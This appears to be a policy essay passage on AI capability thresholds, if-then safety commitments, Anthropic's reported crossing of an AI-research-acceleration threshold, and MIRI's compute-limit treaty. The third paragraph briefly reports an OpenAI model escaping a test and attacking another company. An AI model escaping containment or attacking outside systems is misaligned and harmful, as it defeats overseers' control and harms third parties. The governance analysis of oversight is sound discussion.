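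Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough final figure is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, Cotra's tenfold figure is very uncertain and depends on how much computing power limits research.

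Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI's best model roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's index that month. The main effect has been partial disclosure. Investors learned about the acceleration, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

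OpenAI has had a similar dispute about cybersecurity. After one of its models escaped a test in July and attacked another company, OpenAI still treated the model as High risk rather than Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. For a later model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities. Under its rules, such abilities require safeguards during development as well as before release.

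### The case for waiting for evidence

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a rule that applies only if a certain condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group gave a 25% chance that METR would find those dangerous abilities, and the sceptics gave 1%. If companies had to adopt a $1 billion safeguard only after such a finding, the expected cost would be $250 million to someone in the concerned group and $10 million to a sceptic. The sceptic gives up little by agreeing to the rule, because they don't expect the condition to be met.

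A condition also delays the burden of a safeguard until there is evidence that the safeguard is necessary. Amodei took this view in a January 2026 essay, calling for transparency rules first, as Semafor reported, and for stronger laws if stronger evidence of danger appeared. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. This is some evidence that people who want evidence before they support stronger measures can change their minds when they get it.

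A rule built on milestones works only if the warning comes early enough. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as "well below" the company's human researchers and said its contribution to research was in line with existing trends. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold ten weeks later.

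A safety margin would help. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective computing power between its tests and the dangerous level. At the normal pace in the company's own example, that margin gives people about ten months, but if automated research doubled the pace, it would give them five. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was good enough to determine how large it should be.

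### The case that no alarm will ring

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that any milestone will make people act. It describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly makes it common knowledge that there may be a fire, so people can leave without looking foolish. He argues that no event before AGI will do the same, because experts can always interpret it differently. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

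The announcements of November 2026 fit this argument only partly. Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, while Mowshowitz found its conclusions grim but unsurprising. Anthropic continued to develop AI after disclosing that it had met the threshold. But Yudkowsky also expected people to fear looking foolish if they said AGI was near, and this has become much less true. Heads of AI companies now say it openly. The remaining obstacle is that nobody wants to stop first, and a clearer signal wouldn't change that.

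Critics also worry that small risks from each new model add up. If each of 20 new models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even though a company might think any one of them worth releasing. Comparisons with competitors make this worse, because Anthropic may justify a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models, and each competitor could argue the same. Anthropic's board and its independent trust must approve the decision when such an argument plays a major role, but they could still approve every model and reach a total risk that none of them would have accepted at the start.

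### Rules aimed at superintelligence itself

Some proposals target superintelligence itself rather than the steps toward it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed the statement.

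This reverses the burden of proof. Under the statement, developers would have to wait for evidence of safety, whereas company frameworks let them continue unless there is evidence of danger. A government would still need to know which projects to forbid. It has to use something it can measure early, because by the time a test shows that a system is superintelligent, the prohibition has failed.

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, sets its limits by computing power. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those above 10²², and require supervision of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 such chips would need at least two years to reach the ban's limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use.

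A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in just over two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI and allows the limits to be changed. Anthropic (2026) noticed the same problem in its June proposal for American regulation. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also have large AI revenues or research budgets, but Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later.

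Even a treaty aimed at superintelligence therefore depends on thresholds well below it. MIRI sets its ban at a tenth of the training compute at which Anthropic's proposed obligations would begin, and at roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed in 2023. This leaves a much larger margin for error, but it gives up the main political advantage of if-then commitments, because sceptics would have to accept restrictions immediately for a danger they don't expect.

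### Whether one concern pushes out another

Rules about nearby steps could also make people worry less about where those steps lead. The best-known experiments on distraction tested the reverse, whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published them in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

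In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present effects such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is good evidence that reading a few such headlines doesn't reduce other concerns, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage.

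No published experiment seems to have tested whether attention to AI milestones lowers concern about superintelligence. The closest study is about climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found across six experiments that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a small measure that automatically enrolled households in green energy plans. The researchers think the small measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the small measure would achieve.

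If AI works the same way, company safety frameworks could reduce support for a treaty among people who overestimate what the frameworks guarantee. Anthropic's admission that it can't commit alone to the industry-wide measures might then help correct that overestimate. But the effect could be much smaller for AI, because a treaty mostly wouldn't cost voters money directly, the way a carbon tax does.

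In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that superintelligence is itself the distraction. He describes technology leaders' prophecies as a way of gaining power. If the main question is who can control a future superintelligence, the people building AI seem to be the natural ones to answer it, and surveillance, biased decisions and the treatment of workers seem minor.

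Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that such talk makes the public indifferent to present harms. They don't refute O'Sullivan, whose argument is mainly about who sets the political agenda. Legislators have limited time, and a survey can't show which bills they would have written otherwise. But companies can benefit from true predictions too, so their interest in predicting superintelligence doesn't show whether it is coming.

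Whether a milestone distracts people from the long run probably depends on what it measures. A threshold for help with biological weapons directs attention to misuse by people, and a company could meet every requirement without learning anything about an AI's own goals. The threshold for AI research turned attention to the long run in November, when both Cotra and Mowshowitz moved directly from METR's estimate to how soon superintelligence might arrive. The argument over whether the speed-up was just under or just over twofold was more of a distraction, since the danger is almost the same at 1.9 as at 2.
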